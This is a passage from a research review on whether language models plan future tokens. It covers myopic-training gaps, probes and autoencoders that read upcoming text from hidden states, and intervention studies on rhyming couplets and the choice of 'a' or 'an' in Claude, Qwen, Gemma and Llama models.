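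They also give a task that shows why some simple circuits need pre-caching. The model receives ten random tokens, then has to continue with the token that most often followed "A" among them. A two-layer model can solve this if its first layer marks each token that comes after an "A" and its second layer collects the marked tokens. The marks don't help predict the next random token, so myopic training doesn't reward the model for producing them, and none of the myopic models learned the task.

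On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, Rofin and colleagues' four-layer models had a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The gap of 0.76 is six times the gap for GPT-2, a much larger model. One likely reason is a difference in method, which also means the two gaps are not directly comparable. Wu and colleagues let later positions train the weights that turn an earlier hidden state into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the gradient after that step, which would make the myopic model worse at reading information from earlier positions as well as at preparing it for later use.

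Whether ordinary training prepares a model for later tokens also depends on the data. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on text from a formal grammar carry information mostly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths carry information about tokens much further ahead, even with ordinary next-token training. Within TinyStories, probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well on both kinds of model, so simple syntax doesn't depend on pre-caching. But in the ordinary model, pre-caching helped produce a feature that tracks how far into the story a token is.

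Rofin and colleagues then removed thousands of features, one at a time, from Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained model from Google, and compared each removal's effect on later predictions with its effect on the next one. Features for which the ratio of these effects was unusually high or low were more often about code, mathematics or text structure. The researchers also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead, and these maps relied less on features that mainly affected later predictions. They call this strong evidence that look-ahead in language models comes from breadcrumbs.

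That conclusion may be too broad, because a prepared feature doesn't have to resemble the token it will help to predict. In the sine task, sin(10xₙ) is one of ten values used to compute a later answer and reveals little about that answer by itself. A linear map to future tokens could easily miss such features.

### Whether preparing and predicting compete

If a hidden state has to serve both the next prediction and later ones, giving each job its own hidden state should help. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested this with contexts of 4,096 tokens. They inserted an extra position after every input token. The original position processes the token and provides keys and values to all later positions, while the extra position predicts the next token, and its keys and values are discarded after 64 tokens. This lowered the loss by 0.042 in a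 model with 53 million parameters, and by more at each larger size, up to 0.068 at 1.7 billion.

As a control, Monea and colleagues also trained models that had the extra position but used it for both jobs. Those models improved by 0.021 at the smallest size and 0.048 at the largest. Separating the jobs therefore added about 0.02 at every size, and the growth in these figures came from the extra computation rather than from increasing competition between the jobs. Wu and colleagues found a matching figure with their locally myopic model, though the two experiments differ so much that this may be a coincidence. Either way, there does seem to be a small conflict between predicting the next token and preparing for later ones.

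### In what sense the training is short-sighted

Much of the dispute comes from using "myopic" for several different properties, which janus separates. The word can mean that a model doesn't consider the future at all. Next-token prediction doesn't encourage that, because looking ahead often helps predict the next token, as with the "an" before "accountant". Even myopic training rewards looking ahead in such cases, so a small myopia gap is weak evidence against planning. A large gap doesn't prove planning either, because a model can pre-cache without choosing a later word, for example by marking the tokens that follow an "A".

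The word can also mean that later predictions have no influence on how training shapes the current computation. In that sense it is wrong, because the gradient includes terms for later positions, and the experiments confirm that these terms have an effect. The forum post *next token prediction is a misleading term* calls the usual name mechanically accurate but misleading, because training adjusts the computation at all positions together, often over sequences of tens of thousands of tokens.

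The critics have a point about what janus calls consequence-blindness, which is a separate issue. Ordinary training never rewards a model for choosing a token because of what it will make possible later, and this is the claim that habryka kept. Oesterheld illustrates it with a model that has to write one Fibonacci number and then the next. Suppose the model can work out the first number but is too weak to get from there to the second. It could make the second step easier by putting the preceding Fibonacci number in the decimal places of its first answer, since the next number is the sum of the two. Training won't teach it to do this, because under teacher forcing the model is given the correct first number whatever it would have written, and the extra digits only make its first prediction worse. The gradient terms for later positions don't teach it either, since they run through attention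 and not through the choice of a token.

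## What one hidden state reveals about the text to come

If training leads a model to prepare for later tokens, some of that preparation should be detectable before the tokens appear. Researchers can look for it directly by stopping a model partway through a text and trying to recover the upcoming words from the hidden state at one position. Early studies targeted a few tokens, and later ones targeted whole answers and paragraphs.

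### The next few tokens

Pal and colleagues tried this with GPT-J in 2023. They sampled positions from the Pile, GPT-J's training data, and kept only those where the model predicted the next token correctly. From one hidden state at each position, they tried to recover the tokens one, two and three places after that next token. In the Madison Square Garden example, the first two of these are "York" and "City".

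They compared four methods. Two were linear maps from the hidden state, one predicting the later token directly and the other predicting the last layer's hidden state at the later position. The third transplanted the hidden state into a separate run of GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and let the model continue from there. The fourth did the same but replaced the written prompt with ten vectors trained to make the transplanted state reveal as much as possible.

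Pal and colleagues got the best results with the trained vectors, which recovered the token after the next one in more than 48% of cases. The linear maps did so in about a quarter of cases, and a baseline built from counts of neighbouring tokens did so in 20.1%. Accuracy peaked around layer 14 of 28, whereas accuracy on the immediate next token peaks at the last layer. Names several tokens long don't explain the result, since accuracy on them was slightly lower, if anything, at 44%, 42% and 37% for the three distances.

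The 48% probably overstates what the hidden state contains by itself. To test for "York", Pal and colleagues added "New" to the prompt after the transplant, which gave GPT-J a strong hint. Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence in its next token, from 26% where confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%, so later tokens are easiest to read where the text is most predictable. Pal and colleagues tested only up to three tokens past the next one, and later probes on general text did no better than predictions based on word frequencies by eight tokens ahead.

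### Properties of the whole answer

Dong and colleagues looked much further ahead but in less detail. They used four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the base versions of those models. Each model answered prompts by always choosing the most probable token. The researchers used probes on the prompt's hidden states to predict length, story characters and the other properties mentioned earlier, as well as which option a model would choose after explaining its reasons.

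In the story test, the model receives an opening such as "Once upon a time, there was a big car named Dependable" and has to add one sentence that introduces an animal. The probe has to pick the right animal out of four. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated this test, their probe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer. F1 combines false alarms and misses into one score, and random guessing among four equally common animals gives about 0.25.

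Dong and colleagues' probes also worked, though less well, on datasets they had not been trained on, such as a harder set of mathematics problems. Within each model family, probes did better on larger models. The models themselves were poor at the same task. When Dong and colleagues asked them to estimate the length of their answers before writing, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most chat models did only marginally better.

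These results are compatible with a model that plans its answers, but many of the properties also depend on the question. Anyone would give a fairly long answer to "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" A hidden state that represents the question well will therefore help a probe predict the answer's length, even if the model hasn't planned any of its answer. Dong and colleagues compared their classifiers with random guessing, which doesn't distinguish planning the answer from representing the question.

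### Predictable without being planned

A probe can predict later text even if the model hasn't planned it. For example, Hanna and Ameisen's counting model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When it has just written 4, a probe can predict the 10 that comes three numbers later, but the model doesn't need to represent 10 in advance because it can get there by repeatedly adding two.

In an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Dong and colleagues' animals are like the 10 in this example. They paired prompts that led a model to write about different animals, such as a fox and a rabbit. While the model processed the fox prompt, they replaced the hidden states at the prompt's last token in every layer with those from the rabbit prompt. If the choice of animal is stored at that position, the story should now feature a rabbit.

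It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for every model tested, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In over 70% of cases the animal didn't change at all. This is strong evidence that the models weren't relying on the information the probe had found at the last token. More likely, the story's opening makes some animals more probable than others, and the model uses the same clues later, when it reaches the word.

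However, the test would not have removed a plan spread over several positions, because the model could still read the fox prompt's unchanged earlier positions through attention. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that one would have to change every relevant feature to be sure. Their other reason for doubting a plan is that the words before the animal rarely hint at which animal is coming. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage, where a cat or a squirrel would have fitted just as well.

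Dong and colleagues left the question of causation to future work. For their animal test, at least, the answer so far is mostly negative. Nobody has run the same check on most of the other properties, and the answer may be more positive for some of them.

### The coming paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the content of a whole paragraph from a model's hidden states at the blank line just before that paragraph. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and built their dataset from a million texts that the model had written, with about ten million paragraphs in total.

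The researchers used two methods to recover the coming paragraph from the hidden states at the blank line. In the continuation method, they copied the hidden states from all layers into a fresh run of the model with no other text and let it write up to 128 tokens. In the mapping method, they trained a linear map from the hidden states to a vector of 1,024 numbers that summarises that paragraph, and a separate model called SONAR turned the vector back into words. They scored how similar each result was to the actual paragraph, with 1 meaning identical, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the two subjects were at least closely related, as history and archaeology are.

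| What the decoder had to work with | Similarity | Related subject or closer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 4% |
| Hidden states, continuation method | 0.43 | 43% |
| Hidden states, mapping method | 0.55 | 76% |
| The whole text before the paragraph | 0.82 | 99% |

For comparison, Pochinkov and colleagues also gave the model only the first few tokens of the real paragraph. Five tokens gave a similarity of 0.50, about the same as the hidden states. Facts were much harder to recover than subjects. Only 15% of the continuations and 3% of the mapped paragraphs shared some supporting facts with the original, compared with 17% for the five-token baseline.

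The subject scores may depend heavily on the rest of the document. A model that has written three paragraphs about the Maya will probably write a fourth, so a hidden state that represents the current topic is enough for a good guess at the next paragraph's subject. None of the baselines measures how much this contributes. Pochinkov and colleagues count any content as planned if it can be decoded before the model writes it, and by that standard the counting model would plan too. The continuation method shows, as a probe does not, that the model can use the information in the transplanted states, because an unmodified copy writes on the right subject using only those states. In the original text, however, the model could also attend to everything before the blank line.

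Pochinkov and colleagues next tested when the information appears. They had Gemma-2-9B write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture, and applied the continuation method at each token near the boundary. Averaged over 20 pairs, similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at it and 0.65 after it. The model seems to encode information about the next paragraph only when it reaches it. That isn't surprising if the prompt lists the topics, because the model can then look up the second topic when it needs it. The prompt did list them in a related experiment, where the model had to write about cleaning a house and then about monster trucks.

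Results for a whole document were weaker still. A linear map from the hidden state at the end of the prompt to an outline of the coming text got the subject at least moderately right in 54% of cases, though the prompt usually named the subject. Only 24% of the outlines contained even minimal matching detail.

### How far ahead, and along how many branches

Because a probe may learn the task itself, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues trained nothing to predict future tokens in *Internal Planning in Language Models*. They measured instead how strongly a model's computation on the prompt, A, is related to one of its later decisions, B. Their measure is mutual information:

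I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero if A and B are independent, and is larger the more knowing A narrows down B.

Estimating it requires counting how often each pair of values occurs, which is infeasible for raw hidden states. In one of their tasks, the hidden states for a single prompt contain about 590,000 numbers. They therefore trained one network to compress that whole set into one of 256 codes, and another to compress each last-layer hidden state during the answer into one of 64. These networks learn only to reconstruct the hidden states from the codes. The prompt's code covers every position and all layers but the last, so this method doesn't show what a single hidden state contains.

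Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models of GPT-3's smallest size on two kinds of task. For sentences from an artificial grammar, the information that the prompt's code carried about later decisions fell quickly, to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token after the first. For path-finding, the prompt lists the links of a small network in random order, and the model has to write a path from point 1 to point 2. In this task, the information persisted along the path. When the path had two intermediate points, the code carried more information about the second than about the first, even though the model has to write the first one earlier. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might.

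They also tested whether a model represents answers that it doesn't give. Each network contained two correct paths and a decoy that started at the same point but never reached the goal. The three paths shared no intermediate points. For the prompts that the model solved, they divided the information about the correct path that the model didn't take by the information about the decoy. A ratio above one means that the computation on the prompt favours the unused correct path over the decoy.

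| Points between start and goal | Tokens predicted at once in training | Ratio | Paths solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7.6 | 92% |
| 2 | 2 | 6.3 | 88% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.45 | 60% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.8 | 85% |

The objection about predictable text is weaker against this experiment. The prompt also contains the decoy's links, and the labels of the intermediate points are random, so a model can't favour the unused path just from reading the list. It must have worked out something about which links lead to the goal. That could still be a by-product of searching for any path, without the model keeping a second answer for later use.

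Half the models in the table learned by multi-token prediction, in which a model has to predict several upcoming tokens from one position. This training method mattered far less than the kind of task. On the longer paths, it raised the share solved from 60% to 85%, and information about the intermediate points was slightly more even along the path. On the shorter paths, the ordinary model did a little better. On the grammar, multi-token prediction made the information fall off a little more slowly over the first ten tokens. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent difference between the two training methods.

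Their measure supports comparisons only within one experiment, and because it averages over many prompts, it can't show which path a model had planned for a particular one. Like probing, measuring mutual information doesn't test whether a hidden state causes the later text. The model that counts in twos would score highly because its state at 4 is strongly related to whether it later writes 10.

### Readings that grow stronger as the model writes

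All this assumes that a plan is clearest before the model begins writing. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) argues that plans can become firmer during writing. A human-written prompt differs somewhat from the text a model would produce, so the model's first predictions are uncertain and rely on general habits. As its own output accumulates, the context becomes more familiar and the uncertainty shrinks. An early plan may therefore be a poor guide to what the model eventually writes, which would make its planning look short-sighted.

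To test this, Yan and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to guess the heights of randomly chosen British adults, one after another. Each model produced 69 lists of 60 numbers, with a different starting height for each list. The researchers then used linear regression to predict later numbers from hidden states. The fit was much worse for numbers further ahead, as in earlier work. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, which is the third number after the current one, the fit improved as the list went on. Late in the list, the hidden states accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between lists in Llama and almost all of it in Qwen.

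Yan and colleagues call this planning strength, but the objection about predictable text is especially strong here. Both models always took the most probable token, which can easily lead to a repeating pattern. Later numbers would then become easier to predict without any change in how the model plans. Each regression also had only 69 lists to learn from and thousands of values per hidden state, so it may overfit even though the method penalises large coefficients.

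A second experiment looked at the first steps. The models saw 64 numbers drawn at random around some average and had to continue the list. Llama's first number tended to be too low. When the true average was 10, its first number averaged about −2, but later numbers moved back towards the right value. When Yan and colleagues restarted it from 64 numbers it had generated itself, its first new number averaged 9.4. For Qwen, restarting it this way made no statistically significant difference at any of the seven averages they tried. They caution that free text may behave differently from lists of numbers.

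Dong and colleagues also tested their probes throughout an answer, but found a different pattern. Predictions of the animal, and of whether the answer would be correct, were good at the start, worse in the middle and better again towards the end. In both studies, predictions improved in the later part, where the text already written leaves fewer ways to continue.

### Translating hidden states into text

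Probes can find only what researchers train them to look for. A newer tool describes a hidden state in ordinary language, and could in principle report a planned sentence that nobody had thought to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic built such a tool from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the hidden state from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, and the resulting descriptions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states.

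In a test on Claude Opus 4.6 with the carrot couplet, the tool's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit repeatedly and offered several possible second lines, including "Because he was a greedy rabbit" and "He was a hungry rabbit". The actual line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The description thus included the correct last word and roughly the gist, but its versions of the line differed from one another and none matched the actual one.

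Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then rewrote the description to be about a mouse and cheese, had the reconstructor turn both versions into hidden states, and added the difference to the model's own state at the line break. When they added enough of it, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", so the edit could change the last word without producing a coherent line.

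The descriptions also contain invented details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read them for recurring themes. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it could pick up the carrot and the rhyme from the hidden state and infer "rabbit" on its own. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports cases where explanations drew on the verbalizer's own processing rather than that of the model under study. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) answers a narrower worry, that a verbalizer may simply rewrite the text around the hidden state. It used three versions of one model, each with a different word to conceal. The same text led to three different answers, so the verbalizer must have been using the hidden states.

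Other recent papers test these tools on different tasks. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions of Qwen3-8B's hidden states reveal a blogger's age or an essay writer's native language, and finds that they often do so better than the model's answers to direct questions. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) looks for concepts that take several tokens to name, and swaps hidden states to check that the answers change accordingly. Neither paper tests whether a description contains the sentence the model goes on to write.

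### How close this comes to a complete thought

None of these methods reliably recovers a sentence before the model writes it. They recover topics fairly well, single words sometimes, and facts rarely. A complete thought also requires relations between its parts, and the best evidence for those comes from path-finding experiments with small models trained on 16 million examples of a single puzzle.

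Better tools might find more, but the hidden states may hold less than a finished sentence. Pochinkov and colleagues had their model rewrite each paragraph from the full preceding text, sampling tokens with a little randomness. The new version shared supporting facts with the original only 79% of the time. Some of the content therefore depended on random token choices made after the blank line, so no tool could have recovered it from the hidden states there.

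## Planned words in rhyming couplets and in the choice of a or an

A rhyming couplet is a convenient test of planning because the first line limits how the second can end, several words before the model writes that ending. A model can produce the same couplet whether it plans the last word or improvises it, so researchers change its internal state at the end of the first line and observe what happens to the second. The choice between "a" and "an" allows the same kind of test one word ahead, because the correct article depends on the next word.

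### Rabbit, habit and green

Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise its rhymes, with features for the right sound and the subject combining at the last word to favour "rabbit". To test this, they used a transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the output of the model's feed-forward steps using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They could then trace back from the output "rabbit" to the earlier features that had contributed to it.

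The trace led back to the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features at the final "it" activated features for rhymes in "it" and "et", which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". This happened before the model wrote any of its second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A transcoder copies the model imperfectly, so a trace like this is only a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the model itself by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a feature for "green" from another poem, at one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" elsewhere could have had little effect, because those features are active only at the line break, but adding "green" might have worked at any position.

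The plan also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which helped produce the "like" in "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model dropped the comparison and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

They then added "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the matching word in 70% of cases. Some lines changed completely. After "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", adding the "rabbit" feature produced "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". In other lines, little leads up to the word, as in one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". Neither line rhymes with the one before it, so the added feature overrode the rhyme.

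The 70% measures how often Haiku follows an inserted plan, not how often it makes its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, they couldn't tell whether the model had no plan or the transcoder had no features for it.

### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for both effects, on the planned word and on the words before it, in open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. An earlier version of their study was titled *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* Their simplest task fits that title well, because the model has to choose an article one pass before it produces the noun. They used 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", of which only 105 call for "an".

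All five models chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest chose "a" every time. Among the three larger models, success on "an" rose steadily with size, but only the 14B model passed 80%.

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders with 163,840 features per layer to trace how the 14B model predicts "an" after "is". Features for "accountant" are already active at "is". They feed into features that promote the word "accountant", which in turn feed into features that promote "an".

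Two interventions confirmed that the models use these features. In sentences where a model had succeeded, the researchers set the planning features to zero, and the probability of "an" fell. Where it had failed, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting the same number of random features didn't help. Neither intervention did much in sentences that called for "a", probably because "a" is the models' default and doesn't require a plan.

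Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether boosting the vector for "accountant" might raise "an" directly, just because the two words have similar vectors. They repeated the interventions while holding all the model's other features at their normal values, which leaves only the direct effect. Deleting the planning features then did less damage, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. Most of the original effect must therefore go through intermediate features, as it would if the model worked out the article from the noun.

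The model may also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like "New York". But the same mechanism appears with "is 1", which is unlikely to be a set phrase, when the model has to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The 8B and 14B models always chose "is" correctly, while smaller ones mostly wrote things like "there are 1 dog". The smaller models could do the subtraction, since they gave the right number even after the wrong verb, but they didn't use the number early enough to choose the verb.

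Results in other languages were mixed. In Spanish, no model chose "la" in more than 60% of the sentences that needed it, and Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features there. Chinese nouns require particular measure words, a little like "head" in "four head of cattle". The researchers swapped planning features between ten Chinese sentences, and in the best case the measure word changed as expected 52% of the time.

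The 4B and 8B models seem to have part of the mechanism. They have far fewer active planning features when they fail on "an" than when they succeed. The 14B model has many active in both cases, and the smallest models rarely have any.

Maar and colleagues found a related effect in models with as few as one billion parameters. They compared questions answered by one noun, such as "elephant", with questions answered by another, such as "whale", and calculated the average difference between the hidden states for the two sets. Adding this difference to the hidden states near the end of a question, a form of steering, made the other noun more common in the answers, and the choice of "a" or "an" shifted to match. This happened in all 23 models they tested, which came from four families.

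The two studies are compatible, because a small model can contain a weak link from noun to article that rarely overcomes the model's general tendency to output "a". But the steering evidence is weaker, because every question about an elephant leads to "an", and the average difference may therefore contain information about the article as well as the noun.

In a follow-up, Maar and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B how many of 7 keys are left after 4 are lost. Steering towards "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they put "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have carried something about the number. But this case was unusually successful, and across all the questions whose answer was 3, steering changed the number only 9% of the time.

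### How Qwen-3 finds a rhyme

Writing a rhyming couplet requires planning further ahead than choosing between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each model write the second line. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels count as a rhyme, as in "craze" and "page".

Tracing the rhymes back revealed a different process from Haiku's. One of the 14B model's couplets was "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model started the second line with little planning. About halfway through, features that respond when a line is about to end became active. They directed attention back to the end of the first line, where other features mark the end of a line of poetry. Attention then brought forward the features for the sound "-ayed", which promoted "laid".

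Hanna and Ameisen tested each part of this account. When they boosted the features for an approaching line end before the end was near, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words too soon, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed those features, the same models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously got right. Suppressing the features that mark the end of the first line had a similar effect.

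The rhyme features at the end of the first line could still serve as a plan. To test this, the researchers suppressed them and added strong rhyme features from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is reasonably good for models that rhyme only about 60% of the time unaided. So the models do plan forward, in the sense that a representation at the end of the first line helps determine the last word of the second.

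Backward planning would require the earlier words in the line to prepare for the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen took the original second line and the one the model wrote under steering, removed the last word from each, and had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme equally often from either line. In the larger models, steering had changed the earlier words more than random sampling would, but those changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely.

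### Preparing for a phrase

A few of the 14B model's couplets did contain something closer to a planned word. For example, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while the models continued the openings of children's stories, which didn't need to rhyme. In one story, a girl named Mia went for a walk, saw a cat and started to follow it. With the "night" feature boosted, she "saw a cat in the night". Boosting "dream" often led to phrases such as "a recurring dream".

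A continuation counted as a full success only if it contained the word, made sense and had adapted the preceding words to fit. Even the 14B model met all three conditions in at most 10% of cases, though the share grew with model size.

Maar and colleagues are more positive about planning in couplets. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the last word, and had the model fill it in without seeing the first line. Suppose the first line ended in "brick" and the second began "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model had worded the second line to prepare for the rhyme, it should still write "trick", or another word in "-ick", more often than chance. All the models did better than chance. When the researchers steered a model towards a different rhyme, the lines it then wrote favoured that rhyme about as strongly.

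This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, but their test was less sensitive to weak preparation. They kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it filled in the last word, which could easily hide a slight effect of the wording. The second test removes the first line and the steering, so the model can use only the wording to predict the last word. Hanna and Ameisen's test still shows that preparation contributes little when the model already has other strong cues to rhyme.

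Maar and colleagues also found signs that the model prepares for the rhyme late in the second line. In Gemma-2-9B, steering the "brick" couplet towards "-ain" made the model prefer "enduring sun and rain" to "enduring every trick". Across four couplets, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on such choices. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect the output only near the end of that line. If the model draws on the first line at that point and chooses "sun and" because "rain" will follow, it is planning backward over two or three words.

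Such plans also occur outside poetry. Nainani and colleagues studied code written by Gemma-2-2B, the model that showed no planning when it wrote "a crunchy habit". One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. Before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, it had an active feature for the "1" that would come eight tokens later. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. Most of the tokens between the comma and the "1" are standard code, so the plan didn't have to influence many of them. The model improvised on similar tasks, and sometimes on neighbouring tokens of the same program.

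### Which position carries the rhyme

Experiments on couplets intervene either at the last word of the first line or at the line break after it. In an early layer, the hidden state at "fright" represents little more than the word itself. Replacing it with the hidden state for "fear" is almost the same as changing the prompt, so any model that rhymes will change its rhyme, whether or not it plans. Several of Ma and Rui's successful examples come from layers 0 to 2. A line break has no sound, so if the rhyme depends on the hidden state there, the model must have stored something at that position.

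Probes suggest that many models plan the rhyme word before writing the second line of a couplet. The rhyme word comes eight tokens after the line break on average. At that distance in ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, probes at the line break did far better than such guessing, and also better than probes at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1B to 38 at 27B. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, only the largest models had a clear advantage.

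Most models don't use this information, though. When Ma and Rui swapped in hidden states from a couplet on another rhyme, in all layers at once, the second line took the new rhyme this often:

| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

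The smaller models in each family also ignored the line break. Only Gemma-3-27B makes real use of it.

In the early layers of Gemma-3-27B, which has 62, changing the hidden state at the rhyme word changes the rhyme. Replacing the hidden state one layer at a time shows that this effect drops sharply around layer 30, while the effect of a change at the line break rises to its peak of 63% at layer 33. By then, the model has evidently copied the information it needs for the rhyme to the line break, and the computation at later tokens uses that copy.

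Ma and Rui traced the copying to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, the three most strongly focused heads give at least 95% of their attention to the rhyme word. Replacing the outputs of one, two or three heads had almost no effect, but replacing all five changed the rhyme 46% of the time. A stricter test, which altered only what the heads had picked up from the rhyme word, changed the rhyme 57% of the time, or nine tenths of the peak effect. Replacing the output of feed-forward steps at the line break had no effect.

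Maar and colleagues reached a similar result by steering. Steering at the rhyme word worked in all their models, while steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. Even Gemma-3-27B doesn't rely on the line break alone. It can still rhyme when researchers block later tokens from attending to either the rhyme word or the line break, but not when they block both.

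Maar and colleagues tested whether Gemma stores a particular word or just a sound to match. They gave the models a first line ending in "tight" and steered them at the line break towards either "light" or "night". This changed the chance of getting the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B, less than steering towards a whole rhyme family can. Gemma therefore seems to store mainly a sound, with some preference for a particular word in the larger model.

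Ma and Rui's experiment can't show whether that stored rhyme shapes the rest of the line, because their prompts already included the first words of the second line, such as "until they all", and they scored only the final rhyme.

### Looking back instead of planning ahead

A model can rhyme without planning, because attention gives it access to the last word of the first line when it produces the rhyme. This explains the evidence well for most open models. Qwen3 attends to the first line late in the second, and changing the activations at the line break has no effect in Qwen3 or Llama-3, even though a probe can read the rhyme from them.

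Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the Haiku result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The prompts were the first three lines of four-line poems. At the final line break, Jacopin added features for a new word, suppressed those for the expected rhyme, and let the model write the last line. In Gemma-2-2B, the new word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the added word and still ends on the poem's original rhyme. The intervention strongly affected the next token but did not affect the rhyme six words later.

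This failure might mean only that Jacopin had picked the wrong features. Jacopin also ran a test that used no features, replacing the entire hidden state at the line break, in every layer, with one from a poem that differed only in the last word of its third line. The other poem's rhyme then appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, which isn't a significant difference. The experiment could have detected any effect above 1.4%. The original rhyme word was still in the prompt, so a model that attends back to that word would have rhymed as before.

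Jacopin also shows that a single effective position isn't enough to establish planning. When the prompt ran right up to the rhyme word, steering these small models towards a word from a different rhyme family had an effect at only one position too, but this was nearly always the last token before the rhyme word. Random features also had their greatest effect there, because steering at that point directly affects the next prediction. In Haiku, the effective position was several words before the rhyme, so a direct effect on the next-token prediction can't explain the result.

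Looking back can't explain some of the other findings either. "Rabbit" isn't in the carrot line, so a feature for it at the line break can't be copied from the prompt. Suppressing that feature also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. Likewise, "accountant" doesn't appear in the description of someone who handles financial records, and the model has to settle on that word, or something close to it, before it has a basis for choosing "an".

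The two processes can also work together. A few words before the end of the line, a model may look back for the sound it needs to rhyme with, choose a word that fits, and then write a short phrase leading up to it. This would explain both "sun and rain" and "in the night", and requires planning only a few words ahead.

### Why Claude and the open models may differ

The most obvious difference is size. Jacopin estimates that Haiku is two to three orders of magnitude larger than the models in that study, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with scale in Qwen-3. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2-9B uses the line break and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't.

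Ma and Rui don't know what makes Gemma-3-27B different. The way models split text into tokens may be part of the explanation, since Qwen and Llama merge a comma and the line break after it into one token, while Gemma keeps them separate. But this can't be the main reason, because the smaller Gemma-3 models also keep them separate and still don't use the line break.

The experiments also differ in what they look for. Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from a particular output and found features for whole words. Hanna and Ameisen also traced rhymes back from the output, but in their steering test they manipulated features for sounds, using a selection rule that they say misses many of them. Jacopin chose features by the words they promote, a method that favours features acting on the next token. Any of these searches could miss a plan that the model represents in some other form, so Jacopin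 describes the Haiku result as "not recovered" in small models and does not claim to have refuted it.

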